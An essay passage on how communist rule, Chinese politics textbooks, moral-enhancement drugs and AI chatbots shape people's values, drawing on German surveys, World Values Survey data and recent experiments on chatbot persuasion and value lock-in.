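For four decades after the Second World War, Germany was divided into a communist East and a capitalist West. In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used answers from 1997 and 2002 to a long-running German household survey that asked who should provide financial protection for families, the old, the sick and others, on a scale from "only the state" to "only private forces". They found that people from the East wanted the state to do more than people from the West did, and that the difference was especially large among older people. The overall difference was shrinking at a pace that would close it in one to two generations.

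Self-interest probably explains some of the gap. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, an NBER summary of this research, reports that about a third of the gap arose because the East had become poorer, so its people gained from redistribution. But East Germans were also much more likely to say that social conditions, rather than individual effort, decide how people's lives turn out, which is closer to what a communist school would teach.

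Even the part that self-interest does not explain need not come from propaganda. According to NBER, people could have learned the virtues of communism at school or just become used to a state that did a great deal. To change values through lessons, a government would have to control what children hear, but it could change them through habit, perhaps without meaning to, by means of the institutions people live under.

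In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) challenge the comparison between East and West Germany, because the two regions differed before there was any communist state. The Allies agreed on the border in 1944, along the boundaries of old provinces and states, so its location was neither random nor determined by where their armies stopped. Using the 1925 census, Becker and colleagues found that the future East was already more working-class. In the election of December 1924, the Communists won 9.9 per cent of the vote there and 5.0 per cent in the future West, while left-wing parties together won 40.6 per cent in the East and 25.4 per cent in the West. The gap in the Communist vote was even larger among counties within 100 kilometres of the later border, so comparing only people who lived near it would not solve the problem.

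A regime can easily get credit for weakening religion where religious practice was already low. East Germany's rulers were hostile to the churches, and church life there was weak when they fell. But between 1900 and 1910, Protestants in the region already took communion much less often than those in what became West Germany.

Migration also complicates comparisons between East and West Germans. Roughly a fifth of East Germans moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. They were better educated and more likely to be self-employed than the West Germans they joined, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state. In an invented example, half the people in an East of 18 million and half in a West of 50 million want a large state. If 3.6 million people leave the East for the West, and only 30 per cent of them want a large state, support rises to 55 per cent in the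 East and falls to just under 49 per cent in the West, a gap of about six points even though nobody has changed their mind.

Much of the evidence that communism changed people's values holds up despite this challenge. Becker and colleagues think that communism certainly had some effect, but that many studies probably overstate it. Their objections apply less to studies that look for change after 1990. If the East's politics came entirely from traits that had lasted since 1925, it would be odd for them to start fading when the regime ended, though some of the apparent change could come from Westerners moving east and joining the surveys. Comparisons within the East avoid the border problem. One study found that East Germans who had lived close to the inner-German border, where the authorities moved whole villages and searched people constantly, later voted less for the successor to the ruling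 communist party than other East Germans did. Before the war, these areas had voted Communist at least as much as the rest of the East, so communism seems to have changed people's politics there in the opposite direction from the one its leaders wanted.

Older East Germans differed most from Westerners, but this finding is harder to interpret. They had lived under communism the longest, but they were also closest to the left-wing working-class culture that existed before it.

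Cross-country evidence is consistent with the German studies. Becker and colleagues mention a 1992 survey in which Eastern Europeans wanted more redistribution than people in Western countries did. This makes it less likely that the German result comes only from the peculiar history of one border. But Eastern Europe was also much poorer than the West, and people there might have wanted redistribution for that reason, whatever their schools had taught.

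The gap has lasted longer than the first estimate suggested. If what remained of it in 2002 had closed steadily over 20 to 40 years, between a quarter and five-eighths of that would have been left in 2017. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) found that the two sides were still converging 27 years after reunification, but significantly more slowly than before. Young East Germans also wanted more from the state than young West Germans did, which the study attributes to what their parents passed on. That is probably part of the explanation, but the East's economy also stopped catching up after its first surge, and people who are still poorer have reason to keep wanting redistribution.

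These studies measure how much East Germans' views differed from West Germans' views. They cannot show which side had the better view of what a state owes its people, and West Germans had also grown up under a system that influenced their views.

### China's new politics textbooks

China's textbook reform allows a cleaner comparison. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new high school textbooks, a few provinces at a time. Pupils who started high school in the year their province switched studied the new politics course for three years, while those who had started a year earlier kept the old one. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates in 2013. The students came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009.

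Provinces did not adopt the books at random (richer ones tended to go first), so the study compares changes in attitudes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average trust in officials rises from 50 to 58 between one year's pupils and the next in a province that has just switched books, and from 50 to 53 in a province that has not. The extra 5 points are the estimated effect of the books. Attitudes were not moving in the government's direction before the switch, and they jumped that way with the first pupils who used the new books.

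The government had said in official documents that it wanted students to see the state as bound by law, understand China's "socialist democracy", value the state's role in the economy, feel a national identity that included ethnic minorities, and care about the environment. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic but were warier of unlimited democracy. They were also more sceptical of free markets.

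Most of these changes were between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers were spread. If the answers formed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 past about four to eight of the others. Cantoni and colleagues also estimated what share of the students who would not otherwise have held a view came to hold it because of the new books. The median across all the questions, including those on which the reform failed, was 8 per cent. In an earlier study of Fox News, an American television channel, the estimate on the same measure was roughly 3 to 8 per cent.

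Sixty-five per cent of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or less out of 5, which suggests that many were willing to be critical. This is evidence against the possibility that they had only learned what it was safe to say. The reform also had no effect on their trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general, so it had not just made them more agreeable.

A weakness is that fewer than one in five of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. A year later, Cantoni and colleagues questioned 347 who had not, and the effects were in the same direction for 8 of 12 groups of questions. That is only modest reassurance, since chance would produce agreement on 6 on average, although the results on trust in government and on markets were very similar. Peking University students had also studied their textbooks unusually well, so the textbooks may have influenced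 them more than other pupils. But they are reputed to be the most liberal students in China, so other pupils might have been easier to persuade.

The effects were about as large for the oldest students, who had left school four years earlier, as for the youngest. Four years is too short to show whether they will trust officials as much at fifty.

Some of the new material was factual. The word "election" appeared twice in the old politics books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and local congresses. Learning this could reasonably lead someone to think China is somewhat more democratic than they had believed. But the books also taught that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party, which gave students a new standard for judging the system. Their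 higher opinion of the government is therefore poor evidence that the government had improved.

### Lessons that people did not learn

Soviet leaders hoped to create a "new Soviet person" who would work hard for the common good and care little for private gain. East Germany's communist rulers had a similar ideal. Comparisons of East and West Germans let researchers test whether four decades of communist rule made people more generous to one another.

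In laboratory experiments in 1995 and 2009, students in the eastern city of Magdeburg and the western city of Essen played games that measured fairness and solidarity. Becker and colleagues report that the eastern students were consistently less willing to cooperate, and that the difference did not shrink between the two dates. In larger surveys, East Germans trust other people less than West Germans do, and this gap shows no sign of closing either. Two universities are a small sample, and West Germans who studied in the East behaved rather like their eastern classmates, so the experimental result may partly reflect who chooses to study where. The lower trust may also be older than communism, since church life, one of the main ways people met their neighbours, was already weaker in the East. Still, neither the experiments nor the surveys show any sign that East Germans had learned to put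 others first.

The regime seems to have had more success with values that matched how people lived. East German institutions encouraged mothers to take jobs, and East Germans still held more egalitarian views about men and women long after reunification, though women in the East were already more likely to work in 1925, before communism. East Germans were also more willing to pay their taxes. By contrast, official doctrine praised friendship between peoples, but East Germans met few foreigners, and those who had lived longer under communism became more opposed to immigration. If daily life shapes values more than lessons do, rulers who want generous citizens have to build a society in which generosity makes sense, which is much harder than changing what schools teach.

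This explanation fits the collapse of belief among Soviet party members, which Caplan attributes to their seeing how much better people lived elsewhere. Communism had promised abundance, and party members who visited a Western supermarket could see that it had failed to deliver. Racial hatred came with no promise that people could check so easily, which may be one reason it lasted.

China's reform also failed in places. Students who had used the new books were, if anything, less keen to protect the environment, though the difference could be due to chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students thought environmental protection conflicted with economic growth, which the government also wanted them to value, and that the books covered the environment only briefly. Students' sense of national identity showed no statistically significant change. Those who had used the new books invested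 less in stocks and bonds, as people who distrust markets might, but were not significantly more active in politics.

Democracies have also failed to change people's values. After the First World War, some American schools banned the German language because the government wanted to assimilate German-Americans. Research by the economist Vasiliki Fouka suggests that the policy backfired, perhaps because children who hear at school that their family's language is shameful can side with their family.

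### What the rulers thought they were doing

None of these governments described its aims as bad. China's Ministry of Education wanted pupils to acquire "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". The head of the committee that rewrote the politics textbook called it spiritual material that the country provides for its students. Officials who only wanted obedience would have written the same things as officials who believed them, so the documents cannot show the officials' motives.

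East Germany offers better evidence of sincerity, because some of its rulers gave something up to join it. Six of the 19 members of the ruling Politburo between 1949 and 1961 were born in what became West Germany, including Erich Honecker, who later led East Germany. Becker and colleagues say such people deliberately chose to build the communist state and were among its most convinced supporters. They were presumably drawn by ideals of equality and an end to exploitation, which many outsiders shared, but the state they went on to run had to build a wall to stop its citizens from leaving.

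The Nazis chose values that most people now find horrifying, and many of the young people they taught believed in those values enough to volunteer for the most dangerous units of the war. The sincerity of the rulers and the people they ruled was therefore not evidence that their values were good.

The values these governments chose also tended to serve their own rule. In China, the largest and most consistent effects were on trust in officials. Care for the environment, which would have helped everyone, got less space in the textbooks and did not increase. Greater trust in officials helps a country only if the officials deserve it, and a textbook can raise trust without making officials more honest.

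Three countries are too few to show what governments in general would choose, and economists tend to study the programmes that alarm them. Many schools have presumably taught tolerance or respect for the law with similar success and attracted less attention. The German survey may contain an example of this. Among people born after 1950, who grew up after the Nazi government fell, committed antisemitism was only about a third as common as among those born in the 1930s, although many of their parents and teachers had been through the Nazi schools. But foreign armies had to remove the Nazi government before this recovery could happen, and the Germans who had absorbed its antisemitism did not reject their rulers themselves.

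## What surveys and experiments show about people's values and their wish to change them

Most countries have never had anything like the Nazi schools, but their people's values change anyway. Since 1981 the World Values Survey has interviewed adults in more than a hundred countries about topics such as divorce, religion and what children should learn. Researchers can use the answers to see whether societies' values are becoming more alike without anyone steering them. If they are, it matters less which society first learns to steer its values.

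### Whether countries are becoming more alike

In the twentieth century, modernisation theorists expected industry and global trade to spread the values of rich Western democracies around the world. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought prosperity and security were also needed, because people who have them care less about obeying the group and more about expressing themselves. Christian Welzel, another political scientist, calls this outlook "emancipative". Others expected differences in values to last. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt thought each country would modernise in its own way, and Samuel Huntington predicted that old religious and linguistic divisions would return after the Cold War.

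There is good evidence that values have moved in the direction Inglehart and Welzel expected. *Cultures and Persons* reports that Welzel found emancipative values rising in almost every country he examined, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 countries, growing wealth and emancipative values each predicted the other. Many countries joined the survey late, so he estimated some of their earlier scores from later trends. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which draws on interviews from 1981 to 2008 in 81 to 93 societies, also reports a rise. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* describes a rival theory that countries had to give up ethnocentrism and strict religious customs before they could grow rich. If that is right, wealth from oil or imported technology might not bring the same values.

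Countries can also move in the same direction and still grow further apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries surveyed at least twice between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 questions about values that were asked in all seven rounds. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within each country, and calculated how widely the averages varied in each round. The variation grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

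Variation between countries increased most on seven questions. Six were about whether homosexuality, prostitution, euthanasia, divorce, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and the seventh was about whether children should learn obedience. Variation grew by 141 per cent for homosexuality and 42 per cent for obedience. On these seven questions, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while average answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

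Countries have come to disagree much more about sex, death and obedience, but across all 40 questions the change was small. A typical country's distance from the world median grew by about 0.003 per round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The gap could also be temporary. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over 40 years in two countries, but the rise starts 20 years later in one of them. The gap between them widens to 0.3, stays there for 20 years and then closes. Someone who saw only the first 40 years might think the countries had separated permanently. The real pattern is somewhat similar, since most of the increase in variation on the seven questions came in the first five rounds and the variation has levelled off since.

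But a delay does not explain everything. Pakistanis have come to value obedience more, which is not a late version of what happened in Australia. In both Hong Kong and Canada, yearly income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 by 2020. Yet acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap grew by half. Hong Kong had also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, which may have affected its people's values. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but Jackson and Medvedev found no clear link between wealth and distinctive values in Asia or Africa.

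Meanwhile, the values of neighbouring countries have become more alike. The correlation between how close two countries are on the map and how similar their values are rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. So the first country to steer its moral development would probably find some sympathy among its neighbours, even if people on other continents strongly disapproved.

Countries whose citizens agree with one another tend to differ most from the rest of the world. Jackson and Medvedev give the examples of Sweden and Norway, where most people accept divorce and abortion, and China and Ghana, where people agree on a different set of values. India and South Africa are more divided, but their average values are closer to the rest of the world's. This is uncomfortable because a society whose members already agree would find it easiest to pass a law about its children's values,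 and outsiders would be more likely to find those values strange.

All 40 questions date from 1981, so they leave out newer issues such as gene editing and digital minds. The samples may also miss some groups, such as indigenous people. Since few respondents have reflected carefully on their answers, the survey cannot show whether careful reflection would make societies' values more similar.

### Expecting later people to agree

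Many people think the future will settle such disagreements in their favour. In 2009 the Democratic strategist James Carville published a book called *40 More Years: How the Democrats Will Rule the Next Generation*, but the Republicans won back the House of Representatives the following year.

In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) report six studies in which people more often expected future people to share their views than to hold the opposite views. This was true of political views, such as support for President Trump, as well as scientific beliefs and tastes in entertainment and products, and it was true in different cultures. People also tend to overestimate how many of their contemporaries agree with them, but they were more confident that future people would agree. They were most confident when they thought of their view as objectively correct and not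 as a matter of taste.

Rogers and colleagues found that the belief influenced people's bets on how popular politicians would become, and their political donations in a field experiment involving 660,542 people. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Paralysis through optimism*, Rogers says that people who hold the belief may become less likely to work for the future they expect.

This could make people less eager to fix their values permanently. If a voter thinks her grandchildren will agree with her about abortion, she has little reason to take the decision away from them. But her opponent may expect the same of his grandchildren, and at least one of them will be disappointed. If she later saw young people turning against her view, she might want the matter settled while she still had a majority. The same belief could also make steering seem harmless, since people who expect their descendants to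 agree with them anyway may think an edit would just save time.

People make similar assumptions about the past. *The Improvement Default* found that people who lack information tend to assume things have been getting better. Among a little over 200 participants, those who believed equality had recently improved were less likely to support policies to increase it. This was only a correlation, and withholding information about equality did not significantly change support for such policies. But if people often assume moral progress without checking, they will find it easy to believe that their own generation has finally got things right.

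Expecting others to come to share your values is different from general optimism. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future* (2026) cites earlier research in which people in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey expected more bad events than good in their country's future. A British voter could expect others to come to share her values and still believe that Britain is heading for trouble. If she feared the trouble would make people crueller, she might want to protect her values from it.

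### Support for unending punishment

Some values that people might protect are cruel. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries about eternal punishment. The researchers counted respondents as firm supporters only if they agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, to make evil people suffer extremely forever, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

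These figures are hard to believe. Careless answers could explain some of the result, but probably not all of it. The researchers had removed people who failed attention checks or admitted answering dishonestly, along with some others. "Forever" was one of 11 options, so someone who clicked at random would have chosen it only about 9 per cent of the time, and would have had to meet the other conditions too.

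Comparisons between the countries are less reliable. If each country supplied about 180 respondents, a figure of 20 per cent could be off by six points from chance alone. People who answer online surveys may also differ from other people in their country. A single questionnaire can't show whether someone would still want to create hell after discussing it for an hour.

Larger surveys find that many more people believe in hell. Earls (2021) reports that 56 per cent of Americans in a 2020 survey believed hell is a real place of everlasting punishment for certain people. The share who agreed that "even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation" rose from 18 per cent in 2014 to 26 per cent in 2020. In a later round, with more than 3,000 adults, about 57 per cent believed in hell, according to Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real*. But someone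 can believe that God punishes people forever, wish that he did not, and be horrified at the idea of humans doing it. The question about creating hell is therefore more relevant to steering. Religion cannot fully explain the answers to that question, since most Chinese people are not religious.

If about 12 per cent of people really do firmly support unending punishment, they would lose most votes on it. But a ruling group of ten people chosen at random would have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one such supporter (1 − 0.88¹⁰), who would then need to persuade or outlast the others.

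### How much people want to improve their own morals

A society whose members wanted to become better might use new tools to correct such values, but the evidence suggests that this wish is fairly weak. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people who knew them well answered the same questions about them. Participants were less interested in changing their honesty, compassion or fairness than their anxiety, sociability or productiveness. This was true even after Sun and Goodwin accounted for how much of each trait people already had.

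Reynolds (2020) mentions an earlier study in which 78 per cent of participants wanted to improve on at least one of five broad personality traits, for example by becoming more outgoing or more emotionally stable. Leach and Iyer, who reviewed research on the wish for moral improvement, think morality is different because people badly want to see themselves as good and consistent. Someone who decides to become more honest has to admit that she has not been honest enough.

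This does not explain why people who knew the participants well gave similar answers. Perhaps they were thinking about what would make the participants happier, and anxiety seemed the more pressing problem. People also tend to choose honest friends, so they may see less to correct. That is compatible with the view in London Business School's *People don't prioritise morality* that people want others to be good but are not very interested in becoming better themselves, because someone can insist on honest friends without wanting to change the ones she has.

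Some people want to be more moral. Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral and explain why they might want to make it. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports that people were more motivated to make changes they thought would benefit themselves, and that benefits to others mattered less. Participants described changes they would like to make but might never attempt, so the study may overstate how hard people try.

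Drugs that make it easier for people to change their values may not make them more willing to do so. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as feeling comfortable with other people, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. If people consider kindness or honesty at least as fundamental as social comfort, few would volunteer to take a drug that changed either.

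The volunteers would probably be people who already cared about being good. Cruel people, who have the most room to improve, would perhaps be the least likely to want the treatment. Anyone hoping to improve a whole society's morals might therefore be tempted to make it compulsory, or to give it to people too young to refuse.

### The case for moral enhancement, and its critics

Moral enhancement means using drugs, genes, devices or training to improve people's moral motives or judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* describes the aim as helping people live together more peaceably, generously and justly.

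The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for improving people's morals by biological means in a 2008 article and later in their book *Unfit for the Future*. They argue that human moral feelings evolved in small groups, whose members could do little to anyone far away. People therefore care most about their families, their neighbours and the near future, although they now have weapons that can kill millions and an economy that changes the climate. Making people cleverer might add to the danger, since a few could use their intelligence to build worse weapons. Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education can improve people fast enough, so they want scientists to look urgently for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they thought there would be strong reasons to make a safe method compulsory.

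Their argument seems to require compulsion. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would release a deadly virus if they could. If 99 per cent of people took a drug that removed such wishes, and the dangerous people were as willing to take it as anyone else, about 80 dangerous people would remain. In practice, dangerous people would probably be much less willing to take it. A voluntary programme might still make people more generous about climate change, where the behaviour of the majority matters more.

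John Harris, a philosopher who supports many other kinds of enhancement, objected in 2011 that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong. He borrowed a phrase from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans free to fall. Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing right when people have no choice, and would rather improve their reasoning so that they can work out what is right and choose it.

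Persson and Savulescu replied that some people are already kind by nature, and nobody thinks they are less free than selfish people. A drug that made more people like them would leave everyone able to choose. This argument is convincing for a mild increase in sympathy, which a person can still ignore. It is less convincing for their God Machine, an imaginary computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind only when he is about to commit a terrible crime. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would remove some freedom but think preventing the crimes might be worth the loss. People who agree with them about murder may still question who would decide which crimes the machine prevents.

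In 2014 the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a version of this worry that concerned the power of those who enhance others more than the freedom of those enhanced. A pupil can dispute a teacher's reasons and sometimes change the teacher's mind, so they deal with each other partly as equals, whereas a drug works whatever the pupil thinks of the reasons for it. Sparrow also feared that people who had taken such a drug might claim a better right to govern than people who had not.

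His contrast is less sharp for small children, but it is a serious objection to treating adults. It resembles what remains of Lewis's argument, the complaint about unaccountable power. Persson and Savulescu start from the premise that people today are too partial and short-sighted to be trusted with modern technology. If so, the same failings may make people unfit to decide what a moral enhancer should do.

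### What drugs have done in the laboratory

Researchers have not yet found a drug that reliably makes people more moral. For a while, oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, seemed promising. In an experiment that Michael Kosfeld and colleagues published in 2005, men sniffed either oxytocin or a placebo and then played a game with a stranger. One man could send some of his money to the other, the experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the other decided how much to return. Men who had sniffed oxytocin sent more.

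Later experiments suggested that oxytocin made people more generous mainly to their own group. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues put men into small groups that competed for money. Those who had taken oxytocin gave more to help their own group, but were no more likely to pay to harm the other one. The following year De Dreu's team gave Dutch men dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several others. After taking oxytocin, the men were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with an Arab or German name.

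This would be a problem for the parliament in Rini's example, which wanted its edits to reduce ethnic favouritism as well as increase trust. If both traits depended on the same chemistry, the edit for trust might partly reverse the edit against favouritism. Members of the largest ethnic group would find the country friendlier, and might take years to notice that minorities did not.

It is doubtful that oxytocin does even this much. In 2016 Anthony Lane and colleagues reviewed their own laboratory's experiments on oxytocin, including unpublished ones, and found that the average effect was close to zero. Journals had been more willing to publish the experiments that found an effect. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published their plan, then repeated the original trust game with several hundred men and found no overall effect on trust. The studies of group favouritism also used fairly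 small samples, so they deserve similar caution. They show how a moral enhancer might go wrong, but they are weak evidence that oxytocin would.

Other drugs raise the question of what counts as an improvement. Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2010 that citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made people less willing to approve of directly killing one person to save several. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers of money in a bargaining game where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. A utilitarian might consider the first change a mistake, and someone who admires people who stand up to cheats might think the same of the second. A government would have to decide which of them was right before it could call the drug a moral enhancer.

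### From stated wishes to real choices

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to use a cheap, safe and powerful moral enhancer, so surveys about it record reactions to an imaginary product. Those reactions can change easily with how the product is described. When Riis and colleagues showed people advertising slogans that presented a drug as enabling their real selves instead of enhancing them, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and were no more reluctant to enhance fundamental traits than other traits. Companies selling a moral enhancer would presumably use whichever description increased interest.

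People's moral opinions may not restrain them much either. In the same studies, people who found an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but their moral views did not predict whether they would take it themselves. Someone might take a legal drug even though she would vote to ban it. Voters might also allow a drug they would never take, and then find that employers preferred applicants who had used it.

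People's reluctance to alter their own character may also do little to protect the next generation. An adult who takes a drug to change her sense of fairness risks becoming someone she does not recognise, but a parent who orders an edit for an embryo does not face that risk, because the child has no character yet to replace. The parent may even see the edit as a way to preserve her own values, by having a child who will share them.

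## AI systems that already influence values

Nobody yet sells a drug or gene edit that reliably changes people's values. But hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots every week, sometimes about politics or how to treat someone, and a few companies decide what attitudes those chatbots express. This is a weak form of steering, because users can ignore the advice and hear other views elsewhere. A company can also change its users' values without meaning to, which is closer to moral drift than to steering.

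### How well chatbots persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

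Ordinary members of the public moved people's ratings by 4.7 points more than the control chat did, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points more. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, they still moved ratings 4.1 points less than the AI did.

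The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Longer messages left room for more factual claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could hardly tell which claims were false, so a change of mind after such a conversation is poor evidence that the new opinion is better.

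The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control chat, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found that AI conversations made people over 10 percentage points more likely to sign real petitions. However, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

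Most of the influence fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), American Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think, but only about a fifth of the effect remained after a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also reports that most effects of its AI conversations did not last.

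These experiments mostly measured the effect of one conversation, whereas some people consult a chatbot every day. If each conversation on a topic left a lasting change of 2 points and the changes added up, ten conversations would move someone 20 points. But the total could be smaller, because later conversations might repeat arguments the person already knew, and other people might be persuading her in the opposite direction.

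### Opinions, moral judgements and basic values

People can change their opinions without changing their values. A voter who learns that a tax would hurt the poor may turn against it because she still cares about the poor. Researchers studying whether chatbots change values therefore have to measure something more general than support for a policy.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could change how people reason about moral dilemmas. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind modern chatbots.) They built one chatbot that reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they have good results, and another that reasoned from utilitarianism. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts, only half of which would do more good than harm. A week later they discussed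 the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more on their own. By comparing answers to the two kinds of dilemma, the researchers could estimate separately how much people objected to causing harm and how much they cared about results.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their objection to causing harm and by 0.98 in their concern for results. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the difference in objection to causing harm had shrunk by about two-fifths. People judged the same dilemmas every time, so some may just have remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot.

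A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives some evidence of a broader change. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's objection to causing harm, and a statistical analysis linked this to lower support for 10 of 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The researchers say the chatbot had not tried to persuade anyone about these policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect, perhaps because people who agree that results matter can still disagree about what they will be.

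In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgments of particular acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The 53 participants, mostly in their early twenties, rated how wrong each act was on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for severity when it was below. The harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. The mild ratings, which came from only 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

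The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time, so this might explain the change. Ratings did not change after neutral conversations about other acts, but those ratings were already close to the middle on average. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled this explanation out. The chatbot hardly changed how much people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, so even a lasting change in one moral judgement may not affect related ones.

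Psychologists call the broad priorities that guide people in many situations, such as security, achievement or helping others, "basic values". These usually change slowly, over years. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Some participants discussed the second of three dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. Other participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

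Afterwards, everyone rated how much they resembled people with various priorities. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had only read the summary. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, mainly because the chatbot users cared more about things like success and power. This difference had nearly disappeared by the end of the next task, which everyone did without AI. The chatbots seem to have changed which values people had in mind without changing what they valued in the long run.

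All three companies' chatbots moved people in the same direction without being asked to. A company therefore can't avoid influencing its users just by telling its chatbot to stay neutral. A brief shift could still matter if it happened while someone was deciding whether to take the job.

People's existing values also limit a chatbot's influence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that gave the same facts about American defence spending but appealed to either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. A chatbot persuaded people when it appealed to values they already held, but tended to push them the opposite way when it didn't. On this evidence, changing people's opinions by appealing to their values is easier than replacing those values.

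### When models learn from people who have learned from models

Companies train chatbots partly on what people write and on which answers people prefer. If users adopt an opinion from a chatbot, they may repeat it in their own writing, and the chatbot's next version can learn it and pass it on to more people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually make a population confident in false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

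In one mathematical model, many people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gathers evidence and consults an AI system, which bases its estimate on everyone's estimates. She treats the AI as an independent source, although its answer partly reflects her own earlier guess, so she counts that guess twice. Her overconfidence then affects the AI's estimate and, through it, everyone else's.

The outcome depends on the number of users, multiplied by how much the AI trusts each user and by how much each user trusts the AI. If the result is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is more than 1, early guesses repeated between the users and the AI outweigh all later evidence, and everyone becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, the threshold is reached when the AI and each user trust each other a tenth as much as they trust themselves (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1).

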